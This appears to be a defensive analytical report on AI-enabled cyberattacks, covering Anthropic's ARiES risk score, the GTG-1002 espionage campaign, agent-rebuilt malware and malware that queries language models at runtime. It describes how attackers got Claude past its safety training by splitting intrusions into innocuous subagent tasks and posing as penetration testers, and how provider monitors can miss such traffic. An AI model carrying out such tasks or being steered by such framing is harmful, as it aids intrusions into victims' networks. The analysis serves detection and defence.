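The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues suggest this was partly because more attackers had begun using AI inside victims' networks. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid user accounts, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. It isn't clear whether these last four figures are relative changes or percentage points.

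The shift in methods looks small next to the jump in risk. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, the most common techniques stayed much the same, and Guru and colleagues describe the preference for early stages over later ones as stable. The boundary between low and medium risk may explain the difference. The study doesn't state that boundary, but if it is near the average score of 46.8 out of 100, a modest rise in scores would move many accounts across it. Comparing the average scores in each half would show more clearly how much had changed.

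Guru and colleagues also tested technical skill, a familiar sign of a dangerous attacker, and found it about as weak a guide to risk as the number of techniques, which had a correlation of 0.27. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the other parts of the risk score, after they removed it from the total to avoid comparing it with itself. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is only 7 or 8%. The least-skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026).

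This fits the idea that a model can supply methods its user doesn't understand. But Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tool use, and a user who lets the model do the difficult work leaves less evidence of their own ability. Frequent grading errors would make the correlation look weak even if skill mattered a great deal.

Guru and colleagues also found no significant difference in risk between accounts that used the chat interface, the API or agentic coding tools. About 80% of all the accounts had used Claude Code, so using it no longer distinguished one account from another. The finding is still odd, because the scoring system gives extra points for using the API and coding agents. Either those points are few, or chat users scored higher on something else.

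The high-scoring accounts stood out for hands-on work inside a network, of which lateral movement was only one part. Stealing stored passwords and logging in to other machines remotely were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole group. Fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used Claude for remote logins, though, so the remote-login result is based on very few people. The results also cover only what attackers did with Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that the most capable attackers may deliberately use other models.

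### How ARiES measures risk

The scores in the study come from the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which Anthropic designed to rank cases by how much they should concern defenders. Guru and colleagues give its three parts and their maximum points:

- **Threat, 0 to 35 points:** how clear the user's malicious intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence indicates about them, and how they try to avoid detection.
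- **Vulnerability, 0 to 35 points:** how much the model could help with the requested harm, and how easily the interface lets the user automate it.
- **Impact, 0 to 30 points:** the actual or possible consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators.

The total is the sum of the three. Security teams more often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, reasoning that an attack fails if any one is missing. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* also multiplies, estimating a scenario's annual damage as the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the harm from a success.

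Four hypothetical accounts show the difference. The last column is the product of the parts, each divided by its maximum, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes working malware, no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Creates a working worm by accident | 0 | 28 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
| Has a confirmed victim, but needed only moderate help | 21 | 21 | 14 | 56 | 16.8 |
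| Breaks into many networks | 28 | 28 | 24 | 80 | 51.2 |

Multiplication gives the malware writer a score of zero because nobody has found a victim yet. That would be a bad way to choose cases to investigate, since a provider wants to find the malware before anyone uses it. Guru and colleagues make the same argument about an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The user has no malicious intent, but the provider still needs to know that its model helped make the worm.

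Adding the three parts can give very different cases the same score. The malware writer and the attacker with a confirmed victim both score 56, although the first case may need monitoring and the second an urgent warning to the victim. An account with no recorded impact can score up to 70. Reviewers therefore need to see the three parts as well as the total.

Much of the trouble with multiplying the parts also comes from entering zero when investigators don't know whether there was a victim. Entering an estimate instead would keep the product from becoming zero. Multiplying estimates would make sense for predicting damage, but Guru and colleagues say the ARiES score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Adding the parts is reasonable for sorting a queue of suspicious accounts, although the weights are Anthropic's judgment and another company might rank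 the same accounts differently.

Removing technical skill from the score hardly changed the ranking. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96. So the uncertain skill grades probably didn't determine which accounts ranked highest. This doesn't test the other parts of the score, such as the classifiers' estimates of impact.

### Conduct without a number

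The study's main criticism of ATT&CK is that it had no technique number for autonomous orchestration, in which an AI agent connects the stages of an attack and decides what to do next without waiting for a person. GTG-1002, the espionage operation with the maximum score, worked this way, but its list of techniques could not show it.

All 13,873 observations matched an existing ATT&CK category because the researchers were looking only for ATT&CK techniques. They could not have recorded behavior without an ATT&CK number, however often it occurred, so the match doesn't show that the catalog was nearly complete.

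Guru and colleagues propose new categories that would apply across tactics and record whether an agent was choosing targets, making decisions, or linking techniques together. Anthropic is already developing ways to detect this behavior, so it doesn't need a MITRE number for the behavior to ban a user. A shared number would mainly help other companies recognize the same behavior and compare how often they see it.

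ATLAS already covers some of attackers' use of AI agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group classified Android malware under "Deploy AI Agent" (AML.T0103) because it had a built-in agent that repeatedly sent a description of the phone's screen to Gemini. But the label applies whether an agent chose one tap on a screen or planned an entire break-in. The agent's degree of autonomy is more useful for judging risk than its presence alone.

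MITRE has changed ATT&CK twice since Anthropic collected its data. Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, replaced the "Defense Evasion" tactic with "Stealth", which covers hiding, and "Defense Impairment", which covers damaging the tools that would reveal an attacker (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Defense Evasion was the largest tactic in Anthropic's study, which appeared in June, after MITRE had replaced the tactic.

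Such changes make it harder to compare cases over time. MITRE merged the number for weakening security tools, a technique about 55% of Anthropic's accounts had used, into a new one, T1685, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*. Stealth uses Defense Evasion's old number, TA0005, but covers less. An analyst comparing TA0005 counts from before and after April could easily conclude that attackers had become less evasive, when MITRE had only moved some techniques elsewhere.

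Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) mentions new techniques that target or use AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* shows that the new techniques include direct and indirect prompt injection. The catalog also has entries for "Query Public AI Services" and "Generate Content". An analyst could probably use these two entries to label the finance-staff search and the email in the invented case, and a reader could then tell from the numbers that a model was involved.

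None of these ATT&CK entries appears to cover an agent that runs an attack from start to finish, the behavior Anthropic considers most dangerous. MITRE's summary of version 20 doesn't mention such an entry. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing the gap with MITRE.

MITRE's two catalogs, ATT&CK and ATLAS, are mainly about computer systems, so they leave out much of an influence operation. Google coded "Operation Overload", a pro-Russian campaign that appeared to clone real journalists' voices, as "Generate Deepfakes" (AML.T0088). That code covers the fake audio, but not the story the campaign was spreading, its intended audience or the accounts that shared it. DISARM, a public framework modeled on ATT&CK, has entries for those parts of a campaign, such as developing a narrative and creating fake personas. An investigator could use ATLAS to record how the operators made the audio and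 DISARM to record how they tried to get people to believe it.

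## Recognising attacks carried out by AI agents

When a model carries out an intrusion, its provider gets a running record of the attack, which the provider usually cannot follow if the model only gives advice. After each command, the agent sends the provider a new request, normally including the command's output, and the model responds with the next step to try. These attacks are difficult to recognise because penetration testers use agents for the same tasks and leave very similar records.

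### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what its investigators found over the next ten days. A group was using Claude to break into organizations' networks, and Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It had tried to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the investigators confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded. They banned accounts as they found them and notified victims and authorities.

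The attackers had built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The connections used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to outside software. The framework used Claude to split each attack into small technical tasks and pass them to other instances of Claude, called subagents. Each task, such as checking whether a password worked, looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defenses.

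This got past Claude's safety training long enough for the group to launch its campaign. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't say which detector picked it up or how long the campaign had been running. The case supports looking at what users do over time, since the individual tasks had passed as harmless, but it doesn't show that this detects attacks quickly.

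Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to exploitation, authorized the use of stolen credentials on further machines and decided which data to take.

People appear to have spent little time on these attacks. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, people accounted for only 3–5% of the hours worked. Anthropic's figure of 10–20% for human effort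 is higher, presumably because it includes setting up the campaigns. Anthropic inferred its figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so it is an estimate that would change with the method of counting.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings, reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

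GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, covering 13 of the 14 tactics in the ATT&CK framework, and Guru and colleagues found comparable profiles among dozens of medium-risk accounts. The profiles were similar partly because the attackers relied on public penetration-testing programs and wrote their own code mostly to connect these programs to Claude.

GTG-1002 stood out because Claude itself chose many of the steps from one technique to the next, which a list of techniques doesn't show. After finding credentials, for example, Claude worked out which systems accepted them, logged in and looked for valuable data. To recognise this behavior, an investigator needs the sequence of actions, with times, and some idea of whether each result determined the next action.

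### Signs of an agent, and who else shows them

A high request rate shows that software is sending an account's requests, but not that the user is malicious. At its peak, GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Three requests per second is 10,800 an hour, far more than anyone can type. But software also sends the requests for a shop's customer-service chatbot, or for a company's coding agents that test its programs overnight. An authorized penetration test with the same tools would run just as fast as the attack.

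An intruder scans a network, finds a way in, collects passwords and uses them to reach the next machine. A penetration tester follows the same sequence, because the client wants to know how far an intruder would get. Their tool calls tend to differ late in the chain. A tester usually has to prove only that they could have copied a database, whereas GTG-1002 had Claude download account data and sort it by intelligence value. The data may already be stolen by the time a monitor detects that difference.

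Anthropic also noticed that far more data went into Claude in these chains than text came out. It took this to mean that Claude was analyzing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. A business that has Claude search its own server logs would show the same imbalance, so an investigator also has to find out whose data it is.

Attackers and legitimate security teams can arrange AI agents in similar ways, so the agents' target reveals much more than their arrangement does. GTG-10007, the group from Changsha, ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided up the work and sent it to many subagents at once. Cloudflare, which sells internet security services, has described a similar system for auditing software. Three research agents study the program in parallel, then one "Hunter" agent for each class of attack tries to break it, and further agents try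 to disprove every finding. The criminal GTG-50020 also had agents retest one another's findings before adding them to a report, but it aimed them at other companies' live systems, whereas Cloudflare started by running its audit on a single code repository.

An agent can't continue work from an earlier session unless something has saved its progress. GTG-1002 had Claude keep structured files of discovered services, stolen credentials and progress, which let the operators resume after an interruption or hand a campaign to someone else. Anthropic found signs that the operators passed their access to other teams. Programmers keep similar notes for their coding agents, and penetration testers need a record for their final report.

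Memory may still help the provider more than the other signs do. Some attackers split a task into harmless pieces so that no single request reveals the attack. But an agent that resumes a campaign has to read its notes, which can contain the targets, passwords and earlier steps together. GTG-1002's framework kept some of this information in its own software, outside Claude, so the provider might have seen only part of it.

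Google found that several of the public agent frameworks that attackers download favor speed over stealth and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these frameworks, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

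Frameworks such as ARTEX are penetration-testing tools. A company that sees ARTEX on its own network and hasn't hired a tester has good evidence of an attack, but an AI provider that sees it in a customer's requests doesn't know whether the target hired the customer. The other signs have the same limitation, because an agent behaves the same way whether or not the target has agreed to the test. Anthropic's verification program for defenders matters here because it lets Anthropic ask for evidence that it can't get from users' behavior.

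Providers are also building detectors for sequences of actions. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing signals for multistep autonomous execution, for an AI deciding where to go next inside a network, and for tool use through MCP. According to Hindustan Times, Google says its model Gemini 4 Carbon has monitors for "agentic trajectory", the path an agent takes through a task. Neither company gave error rates with these announcements.

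A detector has to work quickly. Anthropic took ten days to map GTG-1002. A suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortionists went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another of the group's thefts, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. A reviewer who opens the case the next morning can still cut short a long espionage campaign, but would have been too late to stop the three-hour takeover.

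### GTG-20006 and malware that agents rebuild

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor from Anthropic's September 2026 report, had AI agents both use and maintain its tools. Public reporting had already linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. Anthropic adds that one operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz", and that the actor's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage.

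Microsoft's analysis of the hotel WiFi campaign adds a little support because it describes the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. Anthropic also published the names of the actor's malware, which other companies can compare with their own records.

The targets are fairly strong evidence of a Russian interest. Anthropic counted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defense companies. The actor exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts.

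The actor also targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and, to reach particular hotel guests, broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi. Its theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa fits the pattern less closely.

The agents repeatedly rebuilt the malware until security products no longer detected it. This technique mainly threatens defenses that rely on static indicators, which are features of the file itself, such as its hash or a distinctive piece of code. Most antivirus signatures match features of this kind, and rebuilding the file can remove the feature a signature matches.

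A simple model shows why speed matters so much. Let *D* be the average time before security products detect a new version of the malware, and *R* the time the attacker needs to replace it. The share of time during which the attacker has a working, undetected version is

*D* / (*D* + *R*).

The figures below are hypothetical.

| Time until detection | Time to rebuild | Share of time undetected | Versions per year |
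|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 33% | 12 |
| 1 day | 20 days | 5% | 17 |
| 10 days | 12 hours | 95% | 35 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 67% | 243 |

Detecting new versions in one day instead of ten helps defenders a great deal against an attacker who takes 20 days to rebuild. If the attacker takes only 12 hours, the same improvement still leaves them undetected two thirds of the time, and defenders have to find and analyze 243 versions a year. Anthropic's claim that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders amounts to saying that *R* has fallen. Anthropic doesn't say how long the actor's rebuilds took or how often they succeeded against real victims, so outsiders can't fill in the table with real figures.

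The model also depends on new signatures reaching the victim. Some of GTG-20006's malware was supposed to freeze security updates on the infected machine. If that worked, the machine would never receive the new signature, however quickly the antivirus company wrote it.

Security software can still detect rebuilt malware by what it does. The actor's credential stealer had to open the places where browsers keep passwords, whatever its code looked like. Software that watches for this doesn't depend on the file's hash, so the attacker would need a different way of stealing passwords to escape it. Agents might find one, but changing a method should take longer than changing a file, so *R* would rise again.

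Much of the operation also took place in cloud accounts, where antivirus signatures help little. The actor registered its own devices in victims' organizations and exported mail from at least eight of those organizations. An organization can watch for unfamiliar devices and bulk exports even if it has never seen the malware.

A provider could look for the loop itself, since it would repeatedly receive the same code with a detection result and a request to change the code. However, red teams also do this when a client wants to know whether its security products would catch them, as do makers of legitimate software that antivirus programs flag by mistake.

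### What Google saw in September and November

Google Threat Intelligence Group made two statements about autonomous attacks that seem to conflict. On 8 September 2026, it said it had not yet observed attackers using "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". On 16 November, it reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

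The September statement is easy to read too broadly. It covers only a complete chain from a flaw to a break-in, and it may be narrower still. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported it together with Google's account of how attackers use models to write n-day exploits, which attack flaws that are already public. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* took it to be about zero-days.

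The same Google report describes an attack that AI agents carried out unsupervised, so it can't have meant that there were none. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who had broken into an organization's cloud systems used them to run a campaign that stole thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker supplied a simple prompt and a set of instruction files. The agents then managed the scanning, fixed errors and changed network addresses without further help.

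The November finding was exploit_agent, a framework that Google discovered on an exposed server. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch repaired, writes an exploit and runs it. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker using language models to automate all three stages: finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain access.

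exploit_agent "found" the flaw only in the sense that it had to work out what somebody else had discovered, because the software's maker already knew about the flaw and had published a fix. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reported Google's explanation that models do well at this because the useful material is limited to a few sources, such as code versions and release notes. Searching for unknown flaws takes a much wider analysis, so this case is not evidence of autonomous zero-day attacks.

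It also doesn't cover a whole intrusion. The server held scripts for later stages, such as guessing passwords and installing webshells, which let an intruder send commands to a hacked website. But Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reported that Google distinguished what it had seen from attacks autonomous at every stage. Somebody had also set up the framework and supplied its API keys. A Russian comment in the configuration file called it a "pilot". The server contained data stolen from victims, but neither Help Net Security nor Information Age reported whether it was stolen using exploits the framework wrote.

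Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post promoting its defensive products, came out the same day under the headline "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived". That headline goes further than the evidence, which supports only the claim that at least one operator had automated the stages from a published patch to an attempted break-in.

"First" also means the first that Google had identified. In July, the security company Hunt.io had found an agent exploring a Thai ministry's network unattended, as described in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). Anthropic's September report included a closer parallel, in which GTG-50020 used a public penetration-testing platform whose agents looked for common kinds of flaw in live web applications and tried to exploit them without supervision. exploit_agent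 seems to be new mainly because it worked out flaws from patches and wrote its own exploits for them.

| Case | What agents did without step-by-step direction | What people are known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Scouting, writing exploits, testing credentials, sorting data | Chose targets and approved the main stages |
| GTG-20006 | Rebuilding detected malware, much of the phishing | Edited the agents' instruction files and directed intrusions |
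| Six-hour credential theft | Scanning, fixing errors, changing addresses | Wrote the prompt and supplied instructions |
| GTG-50020's pipeline | Testing live websites for common flaws and exploiting them | Aimed the platform at targets |
| exploit_agent | Comparing patches, writing exploits, running them | Set up the framework and supplied API keys |

Google found exploit_agent without a model's account records because the operator had left a server open to the internet. Outside researchers have found several other agent-run operations through similar mistakes by their operators. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server from which an attacker used Claude Code and another agent program, OpenClaw, to support an operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations*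 drew partly on an open directory that contained a list of about 170,000 web addresses. This evidence leaves out operators who secure their servers, and they may use agents differently.

These servers also show how much of an agent-run attack one provider can miss. exploit_agent was connected to several companies' models and to others that ran locally. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes an operator who kept saved work from Claude and the Chinese model Qwen in one workspace, where later agents could read what earlier ones had found. The agents organized the work, but the break-ins relied on conventional scripts, public exploit code and leaked passwords. A provider that served only one of those agents would have seen a few ordinary tasks, while the record that connected them stayed on the operator's server.

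## Detecting malware that queries a language model while it runs

Malware usually carries all its instructions, but LLM-enabled malware gets some of them from a language model after it has infected a device. Its requests come from victims' computers and phones, whereas the agents in the previous section mostly ran on servers that attackers controlled. The model's provider may therefore receive traffic from every infected device.

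### How the malware uses a model

PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG, is a simple example. It stores prompts and a set of access tokens for Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. The tokens work like API keys. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, took the program apart and found that on a Windows computer, it decodes a prompt and sends it with a token to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model replies with a line of commands, which the program runs immediately. The malware uses one prompt to request commands that list the computer's hardware, running programs and network settings. It uses another to request commands that copy the user's documents into a folder, whose contents it then sends to the attackers.

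Other malware families get different kinds of answers from the model, such as the source code of a small program that downloads more malware (HONESTCUE) or where to tap on a phone's screen (PROMPTSPY).

Leaving code out of the file gives antivirus software less to recognize. The model may also word its answer differently each time, so a signature for one set of generated commands can miss the next. But the attacker has to put a prompt, and usually an API key, where the program can find them, and the program can't finish its job if the model is unreachable or refuses the request.

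Malware that was only written with a model's help, like ScopeCreep, doesn't need the model to run, so banning its developer's account would not affect copies already in use. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers had used a model to fill two such programs aimed at Ukrainian organizations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, with useless code as camouflage. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places.

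Attackers can also use an AI service just to pass messages. Gilvarg (2025), a researcher at the internet company Akamai, reports in *What We Do In The Shadow (AI)* that a backdoor called SesameOp received its operators' commands through OpenAI's API. OpenAI could cut off SesameOp because the messages passed through its service. Gilvarg also found malware that sent its messages to a web address that looked like a standard one for chatbot requests. The server belonged to the attackers, so no AI provider would see the traffic.

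### The known families

Besides the five best-known programs, the table includes MalTerminal, which may be the oldest of the seven, and QUIETVAULT, which uses AI tools that the victim has already installed.

| Family | Model | What the malware uses it for | Suspected user | Real attacks or testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Writing ransomware or code for remote access, whichever the operator picks | Unknown, possibly a security tester | No sign of real use |
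| PROMPTFLUX | Google's Gemini | Rewriting its own code to avoid antivirus software | Unknown, probably after money | Testing |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | Writing commands that collect system details and documents | APT28, a Russian military intelligence group | Real attacks in Ukraine |
| PromptLock | OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss:20b | Writing scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Academic researchers | Research prototype |
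| QUIETVAULT | Whatever the victim's AI tools use | Searching the computer for passwords and other secrets | Unknown | Real attacks |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Writing code that downloads and starts more malware | Unknown, one person or a small group | Probably testing |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Deciding where to tap on an Android phone | Unknown | Unclear |

PROMPTSTEAL is the best-documented case of real use. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team (CERT-UA) reported that attackers had posed as a ministry official and sent the malware to government bodies from a compromised email account. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) links the attacks to APT28 with moderate confidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group and MITRE ATT&CK's catalog entry, *LAMEHUG* (2026), later named APT28 without that qualification.

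Simonovich thinks APT28 was testing an idea, because the code was basic, did little to hide its use of AI and existed in several variants. Google lists the malware as observed in operations. Both can be true, because the officials who received the emails were real targets even if the senders saw the program as an experiment.

PROMPTFLUX was less finished. Google Threat Intelligence Group found samples in which the developer had switched off the self-rewriting function and limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google concluded that the program couldn't yet compromise a device or network. Another version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the malware's entire code every hour.

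It's harder to tell whether anyone has used PROMPTSPY. The security company ESET (2026) announced it in February 2026 and said on its research site, WeLiveSecurity, that the malware had not appeared in its telemetry and might be a proof of concept. However, Security Affairs' *PromptSpy abuses Gemini AI to gain persistent access on Android* reports that attackers had set up websites imitating Chase Bank to distribute it. The sites suggest that somebody intended to infect real people, but they aren't evidence that anyone installed the app.

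Researchers also differ on how much Gemini contributed to PROMPTSPY. ESET described the malware using Gemini only to keep the malicious app pinned in the phone's list of recent apps, so that it was harder to remove. Google Threat Intelligence Group noticed that the malware added the goal to the fixed prompt separately, and inferred that the developers meant to give Gemini other tasks on the phone.

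Google's descriptions of HONESTCUE conflict. In the May 2026 description, the program queries Gemini for code to disguise itself, as PROMPTFLUX does. The table follows Google Threat Intelligence Group's February account, which is much longer and reproduces several of the prompts.

MalTerminal uses an interface that OpenAI has since deprecated, so its developer probably wrote it before November 2023, according to The Hacker News (2025). Related files included a crude scanner that used GPT to check whether code was malicious. It would be odd for a criminal to build such a scanner, which fits the suggestion that MalTerminal was a testing tool.

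### Searching files for prompts and keys

Researchers at SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, found MalTerminal by searching for API keys and prompts, which this kind of malware can't easily work without. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how the team searched a year of files on VirusTotal. Each provider's keys have a recognizable format, and OpenAI's contain a fixed identifier, so the researchers wrote rules that flagged any file with a matching string. They also searched programs for text structured like a prompt, then used a small language model to classify whether the prompt's purpose was malicious.

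The key search returned more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025). A key in a file is therefore weak evidence of malware, and the prompt search helped separate dangerous programs from harmless ones. Besides MalTerminal, it found a people-search agent, tools that look for or insert software flaws, and an assistant for penetration testers. The published summaries don't report how many of the 7,000 files were malicious or how many malicious files the search missed.

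Each search can also find malware that the other misses. A program can encode its prompts, as PROMPTSTEAL does, which hides them from a simple text search but doesn't hide the keys. QUIETVAULT uses the victim's own AI tools, so it doesn't need to include a key, but it does contain a prompt.

Malware that keeps rewriting itself still has to preserve some of this evidence. If PROMPTFLUX rewrote itself every hour, a single infection could produce up to 24 new file hashes a day, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the prompt required every new version to keep the same API key, the decoy installer and the instructions for the next rewrite. The model might disguise the key along with the rest of the code, so a simple search could miss it. But the program has to recover the key before each request, which gives security software that inspects the running program or its traffic a chance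 to see it.

### Watching what an infected device does

An organization can also look for programs that contact a model without a good reason. This was easier when few programs contacted models. Gilvarg examined traffic to 151 chat addresses among Akamai's customers and found that legitimate requests closely resembled one another, although no formal standard requires it. They normally name a model and contain a list of messages, and most include a key. The fake chatbot traffic contained only an encoded string, so it was easy to recognize once someone looked inside the request. Many organizations don't inspect encrypted traffic to cloud services, and Gilvarg thinks the attackers relied on this.

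Checking the format of requests wouldn't catch PROMPTSTEAL, because its requests to Hugging Face were genuine. Some versions were disguised as an AI image generator and requested a picture from the same service while they collected documents in the background, so a user who noticed the connection would have had an innocent explanation for it. Organizations therefore need a list of the programs that are allowed to use AI services, since a connection's destination alone doesn't reveal much.

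Security software can also catch PROMPTSTEAL by what it does, as with the malware that GTG-20006's agents rebuilt. The generated commands may vary, but they have to list the computer's settings and copy documents into the folder named in the prompt. Splunk's *Analytics Story* advises defenders to look for a series of system-information commands together with bulk copying into that folder.

HONESTCUE gets code from Gemini and compiles it in memory, so that part of the malware never appears on the disk for a scanner to find. But it then has to download and start another program, which security software can detect.

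### How well detection works

The measurements that security companies have published provide little information about malware that queries a model while it runs. The largest collection comes from the security company Arctic Wolf (2026). Between February 2025 and February 2026, its researchers found 22,331 files in malware collections that matched rules for signs of AI use. Signature-based antivirus products had missed 39% of them at the time. Arctic Wolf takes this to mean that much of the malware was new in structure. But some of the files may have been harmless, as most of SentinelLABS's key matches were.

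About 8% of the files, or roughly 1,800, contained code for querying a model at runtime, and about 7% contained a model key. So at least about one in eight of the files that could query a model had no key, and a search for keys alone would miss them. Arctic Wolf says most runtime use was still primitive, such as having a model make up names or messages. It doesn't give a separate detection rate for the files that could query a model, so the 39% can't show whether querying a model helps malware avoid antivirus software.

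Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on customers' devices. The company's product raised an alert for all 12. Unit 42 concluded that existing defenses work and that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware behaves.

That conclusion is reasonable for the 12 samples, but they are a poor test of the programs in the table. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as querying a model from the victim's device. Seven were variants of FunkSec, ransomware that its developer probably wrote with a model's help, and the most widespread was a fake recipe app. The device records also end in June 2025, a month before CERT-UA made PROMPTSTEAL public.

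The sample of twelve is also small. A product that missed 20% of such malware would still catch 12 independent samples in a row about 7% of the time (0.8¹²), and seven variants of one program are far from independent.

The survey is more useful as evidence of how rare this malware is. Unit 42 found no sign that the other 393 samples had reached a customer's device, and many looked like research code or tests by security teams. It also named no new family that queries a model at runtime. The survey covers only one company's customers, but in the table above, too, only two of the seven families were used in confirmed attacks.

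### What the provider sees

To an AI provider, PROMPTSTEAL's requests look different from those of a person using a chatbot, who usually asks follow-up questions and changes the wording. The malware sends a complete request, requires an answer that contains only commands, and never refers to that answer in a later request. If many copies are running, the provider receives the same text repeatedly from devices that otherwise have nothing in common.

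The pattern can be very strong when all copies share a key. If the hourly version of PROMPTFLUX infected 500 computers that were always on, each would send one request an hour, and the shared key would carry 12,000 requests a day from 500 places. A person or a small company would rarely use a key that way.

An ordinary app might produce the same pattern of requests as malware. Programmers often leave an API key inside software they distribute, as the thousands of harmless files in the SentinelLABS search show, and a popular app built this way would send one prompt template from many unrelated devices with one key. The provider therefore has to look at the purpose of the requests as well as their pattern.

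PROMPTSTEAL would be hard to find by watching each API token individually, because the malware contained about 270 of them. If 270 infected computers each sent two prompts, spread evenly across the tokens, each token would be used for only two requests, fewer than a student might send while trying out the service. A search for the wording of the prompts would find all 540. Moonshot's thousands of low-activity accounts posed the same problem for Anthropic, and comparing requests across accounts solves it in both cases.

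HONESTCUE's prompts are harder to detect because they look harmless even to a reviewer. One is a request for a program that prints a greeting. Others are requests for a program that downloads a file and runs it, as many legitimate installers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks people would be unlikely to judge such a prompt malicious without knowing that it came from malware.

The missing context can come from the device. Once researchers have a copy of the malware, they know the exact prompt, and the provider can search its records for that text. An exact match on a long and unusual prompt is strong evidence, as with the private templates that link accounts, and the search may reveal keys that weren't in the researchers' copy. The earliest matches could be especially useful, because a developer who tested the prompt before releasing the malware may have used their own account.

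The provider that can do this isn't always the model's developer. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder for anyone to run, and PROMPTSTEAL queried it through Hugging Face, so Alibaba's investigators couldn't see the requests. No provider has published how often it finds such malware from its own traffic before someone else supplies a sample.

### What revoking a key can stop

A provider that identifies the malware's key can revoke it. If every copy uses only that key, they all lose access to the model at once, and defenders don't have to find the infected devices first.

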